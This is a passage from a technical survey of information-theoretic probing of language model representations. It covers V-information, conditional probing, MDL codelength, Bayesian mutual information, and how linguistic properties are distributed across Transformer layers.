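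If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, V-information is the target's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

Estimating V-information requires no new experiment, because the estimate is the same difference between label entropy and cross-entropy that Pimentel and colleagues read as a lower bound on mutual information. But when V is fixed as the linear probes, a larger probe no longer improves the estimate, because it measures a different quantity.

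Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the estimate's error, provided that the predictors' log-probabilities are bounded. This limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The limit is looser for richer families of predictors.

The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message raises its V-information about the topic, because ordinary language software can then predict the topic more easily. They also note that V-information is asymmetric, since T can be easy to predict from R even when R is hard to predict from T.

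### One bit that a linear probe can't find

A made-up example shows how a layer can create V-information. Every token has two features, u and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The token is a noun if u and v are equal and a verb if they differ. One layer outputs (u, v), and the next replaces v with the product uv.

| Label | Lower layer (u, v) | Upper layer (u, uv) |
|---|---|---|
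| Noun | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| Verb | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) |
| Verb | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
| Noun | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

Multiplying the upper layer's two coordinates recovers v, so both layers carry the same information, including the full bit about the label.

A linear probe computes a score s = au + bv + c and gives "noun" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). On the lower layer, the two noun vectors are opposites, and so are the two verb vectors, so the scores in each pair average c. The loss on a noun, log₂(1 + e^(−s)), is convex in s, so its average over the two nouns is at least log₂(1 + e^(−c)). For the verbs, the average is at least log₂(1 + e^c). The mean of these two bounds is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 1 bit. No linear probe can therefore achieve a lower average loss than assigning each class a probability of 1/2, and the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

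On the upper layer, the probe can set s to k times the second coordinate. The loss is then log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is 0.01 bits at k = 5 and approaches zero as k grows. The V-information is 1 bit.

Accuracy would have been misleading here. On the lower layer, the linear probe s = u + v − 1 labels three of the four vectors correctly, so it scores 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. But its cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong label for the fourth vector.

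The result depends on the probe family V. An MLP with one hidden layer can compute the product uv itself, so for MLPs both layers have 1 bit of V-information. A third layer that turned uv back into v would return the linear V-information to zero, so V-information can rise or fall with depth.

Larger models show a similar effect. The text of a solvable logic puzzle determines its answer, so the mutual information between the two is at its maximum before a model computes anything. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a nearly linear probe to predict the answers to true-or-false puzzles from the last token's final-layer vector in Qwen2.5-7B. They call this V-probing, but it is unrelated to V-information. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe was right on 80.7% of easy puzzles and 60.3% of hard ones, where guessing scores 50%. On a randomly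 initialised copy of the model, it scored 51.2% and 52.2%. Accuracy then changed substantially as the models wrote out their reasoning, even though the prompt already determined the answer.

Researchers still have to choose V, and the case for linear probes is not conclusive. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) quote the original argument for them, that a deep classifier has to prepare its final layer for a linear classifier. That argument applies best to the top layer. They also cite the objection that networks aren't trained to make linguistic properties linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect them to be. Hewitt and colleagues take no side. They treat V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a structure, which a researcher should choose for reasons outside the theory. A low score then counts against that hypothesis but leaves open whether another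 kind of probe would succeed.

### What a layer adds to the word embeddings

Probing studies often subtract a baseline's score, such as that of the word embeddings at layer 0, from a layer's score. Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw in this subtraction. If a layer encoded part of speech only for words whose tag depends on the sentence, a probe would do worse on that layer than on the word embeddings, because most words are unambiguous. The difference would be negative even though the layer holds exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

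Their remedy, conditional probing, is to train one probe on the embeddings B and another on the embeddings and the layer's vector R joined end to end. The difference in cross-entropy estimates

I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

The layer is now not penalized for dropping information that the embeddings provide. With true mutual information, this precaution would be unnecessary if the layer determines the word, because the gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimate with two separate probes would already be conditional information. But a linear probe may fail to find the word in a deep layer even though the vector determines it, and then the two calculations give different results.

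The table compares them for linear probes on RoBERTa-base. Each figure is the reduction in uncertainty relative to layer 0, in bits, calculated by subtracting entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Property | Separate probes, best layer | Separate probes, layer 12 | Joint probe, best layer | Joint probe, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 (layer 4) | 0.175 | 0.228 (layer 8) | 0.220 |
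| Dependency label | 0.841 (layer 4) | 0.722 | 0.875 (layer 4) | 0.786 |
| Named entities | 0.224 (layers 4–6) | 0.200 | 0.228 (layer 5) | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 (layer 7) | 0.060 | 0.192 (layer 7) | 0.080 |

Part-of-speech information falls by 20% between its peak and layer 12 with separate probes, but by only 4% with the joint probe. The part-of-speech information that fades in RoBERTa's upper layers is therefore mostly what the word embeddings already provided, while the information from context stays usable almost to the top. For dependency labels, the difference between probes is smaller, with a drop of 14% using separate probes and 10% using the joint probe. The other two properties decline at similar rates either way, and sentiment still loses more than half of its peak value.

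The remaining 4% may be noise. Adding an input can never raise the true V-entropy, because the probe can ignore it. But in these experiments, adding layer 0 to layer 8 raised the estimated entropy for named entities from 0.168 to 0.171 bits, and adding it to layer 4 raised the estimate for sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits. The estimates must therefore be off by at least a few thousandths of a bit, and the late decline for parts of speech is only 0.008 bits.

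The result for ELMo is similar. Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer seems better than its second at parts of speech only because it makes words easier to identify. The first layer's lead was 0.04 bits with separate probes and 0.02 bits with a joint one, so word identity explains about half of it.

### Floors and ceilings

Conditional probing sets a floor under a score, but how much room there was above that floor remains unknown. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a ceiling. The floor is the best score that some declared simple input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. With R² as the score, the share of the available room that a representation recovers is

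U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg calls the denominator the headroom. He tested the idea on small Transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. One quantity needed for this is the total precision of the studies, which depends partly on a hidden variance. When he switched to data with noisier studies, the probe's R² for this quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The drop in R² alone would have suggested that the representation had got worse, as would conditional probing, whose gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

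He then computed floors for published probes of language models, including probes trained to read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chat model's vectors. For these user attributes, a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversation scored 92–98%, about as well as the probes. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world did better, achieving 63–77% of the possible improvement over a floor that used only the spelling of the place names.

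His results for Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, resemble the case of u and v. A linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty scored 74%, below the 80% baseline achievable by knowing only who had placed each disc. A linear probe for whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%. Working out a disc's colour requires combining its owner with whose turn it is, as in the product uv. The information is the same under both labellings, but only the labelling by owner suits a linear probe.

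The floor and the ceiling depend on the input and the labels, so they are the same for every layer of a model, and dividing by the headroom between them cannot change the layers' order. They are more useful for comparing properties, datasets or models. For the published language-model probes, Garg had to set the ceiling at a perfect score because the true ceiling was unknown. He warns that underestimating either reference point inflates the share recovered.

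Hou and Sachan (2021) had earlier put mutual information on a similar scale in *Bird's Eye*. They turned whole syntax trees into vectors and estimated how much information BERT's vectors carry about them, with random vectors as the floor and the tree's information about itself as the ceiling. The floor is close to zero, so BERT's score also includes whatever the words alone reveal about the tree.

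### Accuracy against complexity

Choosing one family V fixes how complex a probe may be. *Pareto Probing* instead varies the complexity and plots accuracy against it. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes for a representation form its frontier. If one representation's frontier lies entirely above another's, that representation is better at every level of complexity. If the frontiers cross, which representation is better depends on how complex a probe one allows. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting that number without the curve.

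They argue for considering the whole curve because each end gives a useless answer. Judging by accuracy alone describes the sentence more than the representation. If only simplicity matters, the best representation is a plain list of word identities, because a very simple probe can't use much else.

They measured complexity in two main ways. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels across tokens, retrained the probe and recorded how many of the shuffled labels it could memorise. Unlike a control task, this method scores the probe on its own training data.

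When complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot and fastText vectors beat multilingual BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This result deserves some suspicion because the norm depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every coordinate lets a probe make the same predictions with weights half as large. One-hot vectors were also the only ones that training could adjust, and the stated penalty covers only the probe's matrix, so training could have encoded part of the task in those vectors without increasing the measured complexity.

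Under the memorisation measure, simple probes did about as well as complex ones on both parts of speech and dependency labels, so the curves were nearly flat. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that these tasks are too easy and turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. On this task, the contextual models scored higher in English, with hypervolumes of 0.57 for BERT and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and 0.54 for RoBERTa, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi, which has very little annotated text, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT (0.27 against 0.25).

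### Information for someone with limited data

V-information assumes enough data to find the best probe in V. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop that assumption. They define information for an agent, which here means a family of probes with a prior over their weights. After N labelled examples d_N, the agent updates its prior and predicts new labels. Its Bayesian entropy is the average loss of those predictions on labels that follow the true distribution, and the Bayesian mutual information is

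I_θ(R→T|d_N) = H_θ(T|d_N) − H_θ(T|R, d_N)

This quantity can be negative, as a simplified version of their example shows. Two fair coins are tossed independently. An agent who has seen no tosses believes that each coin is fair but that they match two times in three. If the agent predicts the second coin without looking at the first, its average log loss is 1 bit. If it looks first, it gives the true result a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so its average log loss is 1.085 bits. The first coin has therefore provided −0.085 bits. The true mutual information is zero, and the agent would learn this after seeing enough tosses.

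Under standard conditions on the prior, as the number of training examples N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information if the model family contains the true distribution, and V-information if it doesn't. A layer can raise Bayesian mutual information by making the labels easier to learn.

The measure is also closely related to codelength. The online code, when Alice and Bob update after every label, adds up the agent's losses along the way. Recall the two invented layers whose codelengths for 1,000 labels from four equally common classes were 600 and 800 bits. Without the vectors, each label costs 2 bits, so the information that each layer provides per label is:

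| Labels already seen | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Multiplying each row by the size of the next block and adding the results gives 1,400 bits for layer A and 1,200 for layer B. These totals equal the number of bits each layer saves over the 2,000-bit uniform code. Bayesian mutual information is the height of the learning curve at one point, and the saving in codelength is the area under the curve. If the best probe in V reaches 0.3 bits per label on both layers, the two layers have equal V-information.

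Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure because codelength grows without limit as the number of labels increases. This objection is weak, since one can divide the codelength by the number of labels. They make the same objection to surplus description length, but although the surplus diverges if the target loss ε is the lowest possible, it stays finite if ε is slightly higher.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For part-of-speech tagging in English, random vectors slowly caught up with fastText as data grew, which fits the theory, because both identify the word and nothing more. ALBERT made the tags easier to extract than BERT or RoBERTa. Pimentel and Cotterell take these results as evidence against the claim in *Pareto Probing* that the field needs harder tasks, since tagging does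 distinguish between representations when labels are scarce.

BERT-like models gave negative information about English dependency labels when there were few examples. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting under a weak prior. Their approximation may have contributed, because each agent kept only its most probable set of weights. A fully Bayesian agent would average over many sets and should be less confident after a handful of examples.

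*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) scores a representation by its Bayesian evidence, the probability of the whole set of labels under a probe's prior. The negative logarithm of the evidence is the Bayesian codelength, so the method is close to MDL probing. Unlike MDL probing, it also searches many kinds of probe and keeps the one with the highest evidence for each representation. On 28 tasks, random vectors never beat trained ones. The best probe was sometimes nonlinear, which is a reason not to treat linear probes as the standard for how easily information can be extracted.

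### Five measures compared

| Measure | What it measures | What it assumes about the probe | Can it rise with depth? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of labels that the probe's top guess gets right | One architecture, training set and group of settings | Yes | How often is this probe right? |
| Codelength | Bits needed to send the labels, including the cost of learning the probe | An architecture, with a prior or a training schedule | Yes, and it can fall; shorter is better | How much does the layer help in learning these n labels? |
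| Mutual information | Reduction in uncertainty for an ideal reader | Nothing; a real probe gives a lower bound | Not for a whole sentence; for one token, when attention adds context | How much could anyone learn about the label? |
| V-information | Reduction in uncertainty for the best probe in V | A stated family and enough data to find its best member | Yes | Can probes of this form use the layer? |
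| Bayesian mutual information | Reduction in uncertainty after N examples, possibly negative | A family, a prior and the examples seen | Yes | How much does the layer help someone who has seen N examples? |

### Where the two proposals of 2020 conflict

Voita and Titov's finding that training shortens the codelength is compatible with the equal-information theorem, because codelength depends on how hard the labels are to learn from a representation and mutual information doesn't. In a single run of the online code, the loss on the last block estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, and the sum over all blocks is the codelength. For the invented layers A and B, the bounds are equal and the codelengths differ by 200 bits.

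The proposals conflict over which probe to prefer. Suppose a small probe takes 100 bits to describe and then needs 0.5 bits per label, while a large one takes 300 bits and needs 0.4. The large probe is always better for estimating mutual information, because its bound is 0.1 bits tighter. But the small probe has the shorter codelength with 1,000 labels (600 bits against 700), and the large one has the shorter codelength with 10,000 (4,300 against 5,100). In this example the two measures disagree only below 2,000 labels, so the conflict matters most for properties with little annotated text.

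They also disagree about what a probe is for, and more data can't settle that. Pimentel and colleagues inferred from their theorem that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. This seems the better inference, because an encrypted text and its plain version differ in a way that matters to any reader with limited time. Pimentel's later papers moved in the same direction. *Pareto Probing* agrees that probing for accuracy alone is "nonsensical" as a way to study representations, and Pimentel and Cotterell fault the 2020 analysis for considering only what happens with unlimited data.

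## Which Transformer layers encode a linguistic property best?

To make a layer profile, a researcher trains a separate probe on the vectors from each layer. The profile for BERT-base has thirteen points, one for layer 0 and one for each of the twelve layers above it. Voita and Titov's online code requires ten training runs per layer, so profiling one property requires 130 runs. An older method needs only one probe for the whole model, but its profiles can be badly misleading.

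### One probe for all the layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave a single probe a weighted sum of every layer's vectors. The probe's input for token i is

hᵢ = γ Σ s_ℓ hᵢ(ℓ)

The scalar mixing weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and γ together with the probe's own parameters. Tenney and colleagues took a high weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the property. They summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, Σ ℓ s_ℓ, the average layer number weighted by s_ℓ.

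In 24-layer BERT, the centres of gravity followed the order in which older language software processed a sentence: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, then coreference. The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for relations between nouns were nearly uniform.

Tenney and colleagues also tried cumulative scoring. They trained one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score on held-out text. This put the tasks in much the same order as the mixing weights did, but at different depths in BERT. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow cues are enough to guess many examples in the early layers, and that harder examples need the later layers.

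The probe learns its mixing weights from the training data alone, so, as *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out, they don't show how important a layer is for unseen data. That paper applied the method to a Dutch BERT and to multilingual BERT. The weights formed smooth curves across layers even though the probe had no information about which layers were neighbours, so they aren't just noise. But they are relative, and if two layers contain the same information, the probe can divide the weight between them in any proportion without losing accuracy.

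### Short vectors get large weights

The more serious problem is that a layer's contribution to the sum depends on the length (norm) of its vectors as well as on its weight. Suppose the vectors at layer 0 have length 1, those at layer 6 have length 10, and the probe does best when both layers contribute equally. The weights must then be 0.91 for layer 0 and 0.09 for layer 6, which puts the centre of gravity at 0.09 × 6 ≈ 0.5. If all the vectors had the same length, the weights would be equal and the centre would be at 3, even though the information in the two layers would be the same.

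In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues measured the lengths of the vectors for 500 tokens in BERT and in XLNet, a related model from 2019. BERT's vectors have similar lengths at every layer, but XLNet's are far shorter at layer 0 than at any other layer. In 2020, Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight on layer 0 only compensates for its short vectors.

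One remedy is to rescale all vectors to the same length before mixing them. Fayyaz and colleagues tried this too, but for their main results they trained a separate probe on each layer and computed its online codelength. These results count strongly against Toshniwal and colleagues' conclusion. On all five tasks they tested, layer 0 had the lowest compression of XLNet's thirteen layers, and for coreference it reached 2.65 against 3.97 at the best layer. (Codelength may not be completely independent of vector length either, since a probe can learn more slowly from very small inputs.)

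### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues compared three twelve-layer models trained on different prediction tasks. BERT fills in masked words. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in a shuffled order, using the words already revealed to predict each one. ELECTRA detects which words in a text have been replaced by a smaller network.

The table gives the highest compression (uniform codelength divided by achieved codelength) that any layer reached, with the number of that layer in brackets.

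| Task | Classes | Training labels | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 49 | 203,919 | 15.25 (8) | 14.13 (6) | 16.15 (8) |
| Named entities | 18 | 128,738 | 16.87 (9) | 15.46 (4) | 16.88 (6) |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 598,983 | 13.94 (7) | 13.32 (4) | 14.44 (7) |
| Coreference | 2 | 207,830 | 4.58 (9) | 3.97 (9) | 5.88 (10) |
| Relations between nouns | 19 | 6,851 | 3.04 (9) | 2.97 (10) | 3.37 (8) |

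ELECTRA has the highest compression on every task, although its lead over BERT on named entities is negligible. In all three models, compression rises from layer 0 to a peak between layers 4 and 10, then falls towards the last layer. For dependency labels, compression falls between the peak and layer 12 by 27% in BERT, 49% in XLNet and 16% in ELECTRA.

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in later ones, but the best layer for each task supports this only in part. XLNet peaks earlier than BERT on three tasks, but at the same layer on coreference and one layer later on relations. ELECTRA peaks later than BERT only on coreference, and on named entities it peaks three layers earlier. The models differ more consistently in how much linguistic knowledge their upper layers lose.

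They argue that BERT and XLNet have to recover the identity of particular words in their top layers, a fairly superficial task, while detecting a replaced word requires a vector that still reflects the context. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, such as XLNet's architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

### What the centre of gravity hides

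The conclusion about earlier and later layers rests mainly on a new version of the centre of gravity. Fayyaz and colleagues replaced the mixing weights with the compression c_ℓ of each layer:

centre = Σ ℓ c_ℓ / Σ c_ℓ

The result is hard to interpret because even a layer whose vectors are useless has a compression of about 1, not 0. If all layers have the same compression, the centre is the middle of the model, which is layer 6 for these three models. A nearly flat profile therefore has a centre near layer 6 wherever its peak is.

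Suppose a model has layers 0 to 4 with compressions of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 12. The last layer is clearly the best, but the centre is 108/52 = 2.08, close to the middle layer. If the compressions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last layer is still better by 2, but the centre is 18/7 = 2.57. Subtracting the lowest value from every layer first turns both profiles into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, which puts both centres at layer 4.

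We can calculate the centres from the compressions that Fayyaz and colleagues published, with and without this correction:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Dependency labels, minimum subtracted | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Named entities | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Named entities, minimum subtracted | 7.3 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Coreference | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
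| Coreference, minimum subtracted | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without the correction, all fifteen centres (five tasks for each of three models) lie between 6.0 and 6.8, though the best layers range from 4 to 10. XLNet has the earliest centre on every task, so that part of the conclusion holds. ELECTRA's centre is clearly later than BERT's on dependency labels and coreference, almost the same on semantic roles and relations, and earlier on named entities.

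The order of the tasks also changes with the measure. Tenney and colleagues placed dependencies before semantic roles. When measured by compression, semantic roles have the earlier centre in all three models, and in BERT they peak at layer 7 while dependency labels peak at layer 8. These differences are too small to establish a new order, but they cast doubt on the finer steps of the "pipeline".

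### What fine-tuning changes

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and repeated the probing. The centres of gravity mostly moved to earlier layers. For dependency labels, we calculate shifts of 0.1 layers in BERT, 0.15 in ELECTRA and 0.3 in XLNet.

Most of this shift comes from compression falling in the top layers. After fine-tuning, XLNet's best layer for dependency labels was still layer 6, where compression fell only slightly, from 14.13 to 13.54. At layer 12, it fell from 7.26 to 3.08, so encoding the labels took 363 kbits instead of 154. Compression at layer 12 fell less in BERT (from 11.06 to 9.76) and ELECTRA (from 13.62 to 11.98). Some of XLNet's middle layers improved on named entities, with the highest compression rising from 15.46 to 15.91.

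A second method, representational similarity analysis, gave similar results. It compares two sets of vectors by checking whether the same pairs of sentences are close together in both. By this measure, fine-tuning changed XLNet drastically but mainly affected the top layers of BERT and ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues plausibly suggest that XLNet's top layers had the least linguistic information to begin with and were the easiest to repurpose.

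They also trained classifiers for MNLI itself on each layer of the original models. The most useful layers were shallow in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and deep in ELECTRA, a pattern much like that of the compression profiles. This shows that the two kinds of score vary together, but not whether a model's own output depends on its best layer.

### The same network with three training objectives

An earlier experiment better isolated the effect of the training objective. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer Transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on three tasks. One model predicted the next word, another filled in masked words as BERT does, and the third was the encoder of a translation system.

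They wanted the mutual information between a token's vector and the token's identity. Because vectors hardly ever repeat, they had to group them before counting. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, and sorted them into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then replaced each vector with the number of its cluster and calculated the mutual information between clusters and tokens from how often they occur together.

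In the next-word model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth. In the translation encoder it fell more slowly, presumably because the decoder still needs the token's identity to translate it. In the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

Voita and colleagues also examined tokens they had replaced at random, where the masked model had to recover a different word from the one in the input. Information about the input word fell with depth, while information about the correct word rose. In the next-word model, information about the current word likewise fell while information about the next word rose. They describe the masked model as first encoding the context and then reconstructing the token.

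This fits the late decline in linguistic information that Fayyaz and colleagues later found in BERT. Voita and colleagues also checked it with CCG supertags, which are fine-grained grammatical labels. They measured what share of the nearest neighbours of a token's vector had the same supertag as the token. In the masked model, this share fell in the upper layers. In the next-word model, information about the part of the supertag that depends on earlier words first increased, then decreased while information about later words grew.

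Replacing a vector by its cluster can only remove information, so the curves don't estimate everything a vector contains. K-means keeps the distinctions that put vectors far apart. A falling curve may therefore mean that token identity accounts for less of the distance between vectors, even if an ideal decoder could still recover it. The counts are also sparse, because 10,000 clusters and 1,000 tokens have 10 million possible combinations, twice the number of occurrences. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are difficult, and they used other methods for the rest of the paper. Their nearest-neighbour test for token identity produced a very similar plot, which makes the pattern more credible.

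### A late peak for gender

MDL probing doesn't always find a decline in the top layers. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used a dataset of 396,347 biographies to compute online codes for the gender of the person described. They tested two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA Embeddings, a newer encoder for document search. Compression fell through most of the model, at one point below that of a randomly initialised copy, and then rose to its highest value at the final layer.

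This is almost the opposite of what Fayyaz and colleagues found, though both studies used the online code and included BERT-base. An obvious possible explanation is that they probed different properties, since gender here is a label for a whole text, whereas a dependency label concerns one or two words.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform codelength, so lower values should indicate more information, yet they interpret higher values that way. Their interpretation holds if the formula is a mistake, but if the plotted values follow it, the layer profile is reversed and gender is hardest to extract at the final layer. Publishing the codelengths in bits, as Fayyaz and colleagues did, would show which is the case.

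### Information about the next word

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, studied how much each layer reveals about the next word in GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that they had fine-tuned. Their estimate needs neither a probe nor clusters. For every pair of examples, they compute the similarity between the two hidden vectors and store the results in a matrix G_Z, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. They do the same for the embeddings of the correct next words, which gives G_Y. The entropy of such a matrix is H(G) = −tr(G log G), which is high when the examples are spread out and low when they are all alike. The estimated information is

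I(Z;Y) = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) − H(G_Z ∘ G_Y)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The estimate tends to be high if examples with similar hidden vectors also have similar next words.

Across models and tasks, it rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper middle of the model and fell in the last few layers. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small had to continue an arithmetic progression that wraps around at a fixed number K. The training data used K = 13, and some of the test data used other values. Chang and colleagues also recorded the model's accuracy when they read its answer from an earlier layer.

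| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy with K = 13, % | Accuracy with other K, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2 | 52.7 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2 | 50.0 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the layers around the peak hold information that generalises and that the last layers memorise the training patterns. The drop from 56.9% to 50.0% on unfamiliar progressions gives this some support.

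The estimate can't be the mutual information in the ordinary sense. It has the same value at layers 6 and 12, yet the answers are all wrong at layer 6 and mostly right at layer 12. If the 13 possible answers are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that an accuracy of 93.2% requires at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer. The vector at layer 12 must contain those bits, because the model computes its answer from that vector. The match between two patterns of similarity collapses at the last layer, and that match depends on how the vectors are arranged.

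Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found the opposite profile using a different measure. They trained an autoencoder to summarise each group of hidden vectors as one code from a finite list, then computed mutual information by counting pairs of codes, much as Voita and colleagues did with clusters. In an eight-layer model trained on web text, the last layers and the most recent tokens shared the most information with the model's "decision state" for the next word.

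That state is the final layer's vector, and each layer adds something to its input and passes on the result, so the layers closest to it should resemble it most. The method seems more useful for Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' main question, which was how far ahead a model plans. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden vectors shared with later decision states fell to about a fifth by the tenth generated token. On a path-finding task, it stayed high for later steps, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate step than for the first.

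They chose codes over probes because a probe's loss also depends on the probe's capacity and the complexity of its target. They acknowledge that their own figures depend on the autoencoder, so they compare values only within one experiment.

### Current models, measured by accuracy

The largest recent studies of layers use accuracy or a related measure. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Linear probes predicted the lexeme with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell with depth, most sharply in Turkish, where it dropped from about 95% to 25%. No layer was clearly best for inflection, because accuracy stayed above 90% at most depths in every language except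 Turkish, where it was 80–90%.

Li and Subramani also report selectivity, which is accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones. It was 0.4–0.6 for inflection and near zero for lexemes. They infer that lexeme accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations, but a low value is expected for lexemes because the control task also amounts to recognising the word. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to compare layers when the property is so close to word identity.

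In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models with up to 32 billion parameters for 58 properties of words, mostly from human ratings and reaction times. The properties include how often a word occurs, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. Each probe was a linear regression, scored by its R² on real ratings minus its R² on shuffled ones. They obtained the word vectors in three ways: from the word alone, from the word in a fixed question about its meaning, and by averaging over 50 natural sentences.

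The method of obtaining the vectors affected the profile about as much as the choice of model did. Vectors for isolated words gave lower scores, and their profiles varied more and peaked later. Vectors for words in context had flatter profiles, which stayed at 80–90% of their peak through much of the model. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model.

The best layer also depended on the score used. Among the encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by plain R² but 7% by the corrected score, which subtracts R² on shuffled ratings. R² on shuffled ratings was negative, as low as −0.58, so the correction can raise a layer's score because the regression on that layer overfits badly to random ratings.

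In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) compared vectors from different points inside each layer of nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. They trained linear probes on 24 text-classification tasks, so their results are more about properties such as topic and sentiment than about grammar. The probes performed best 50–70% of the way through the model.

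Choosing the layer and the point within it together gave the largest gains. In all but one model, choosing only the layer helped at least as much as choosing only the point within the final layer. In Qwen3 8B, average accuracy was 57.6% on the final layer's output, 58.3% on the output at 60% depth, and 61.1% on the rescaled vector that enters the layer's MLP at that same depth. Over all nine models, moving to 60% depth gained about half a point on average, and taking the rescaled vector there gained 2.4 points. Rescaling a vector adds no information to it, so the difference is in how easily a probe can extract the information. Each probe received an average over all the tokens in a text, so rescaling may have helped by stopping a few very long vectors from dominating the average.

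### Which patterns recur

The most robust finding is that the final layer is rarely the best place to probe for a word's grammar or meaning. This holds for codelength in encoders from 2019 and 2020 and for linear probes in models from 2025. One explanation is that the training objective requires the last layers to predict particular words. Part of the decline in these layers may also come from the loss of word identity, because conditional probing, which supplies the word embeddings separately, removed most of the decline for parts of speech in RoBERTa. The exceptions involve other targets, such as the gender of a biography's subject or the model's own next word.

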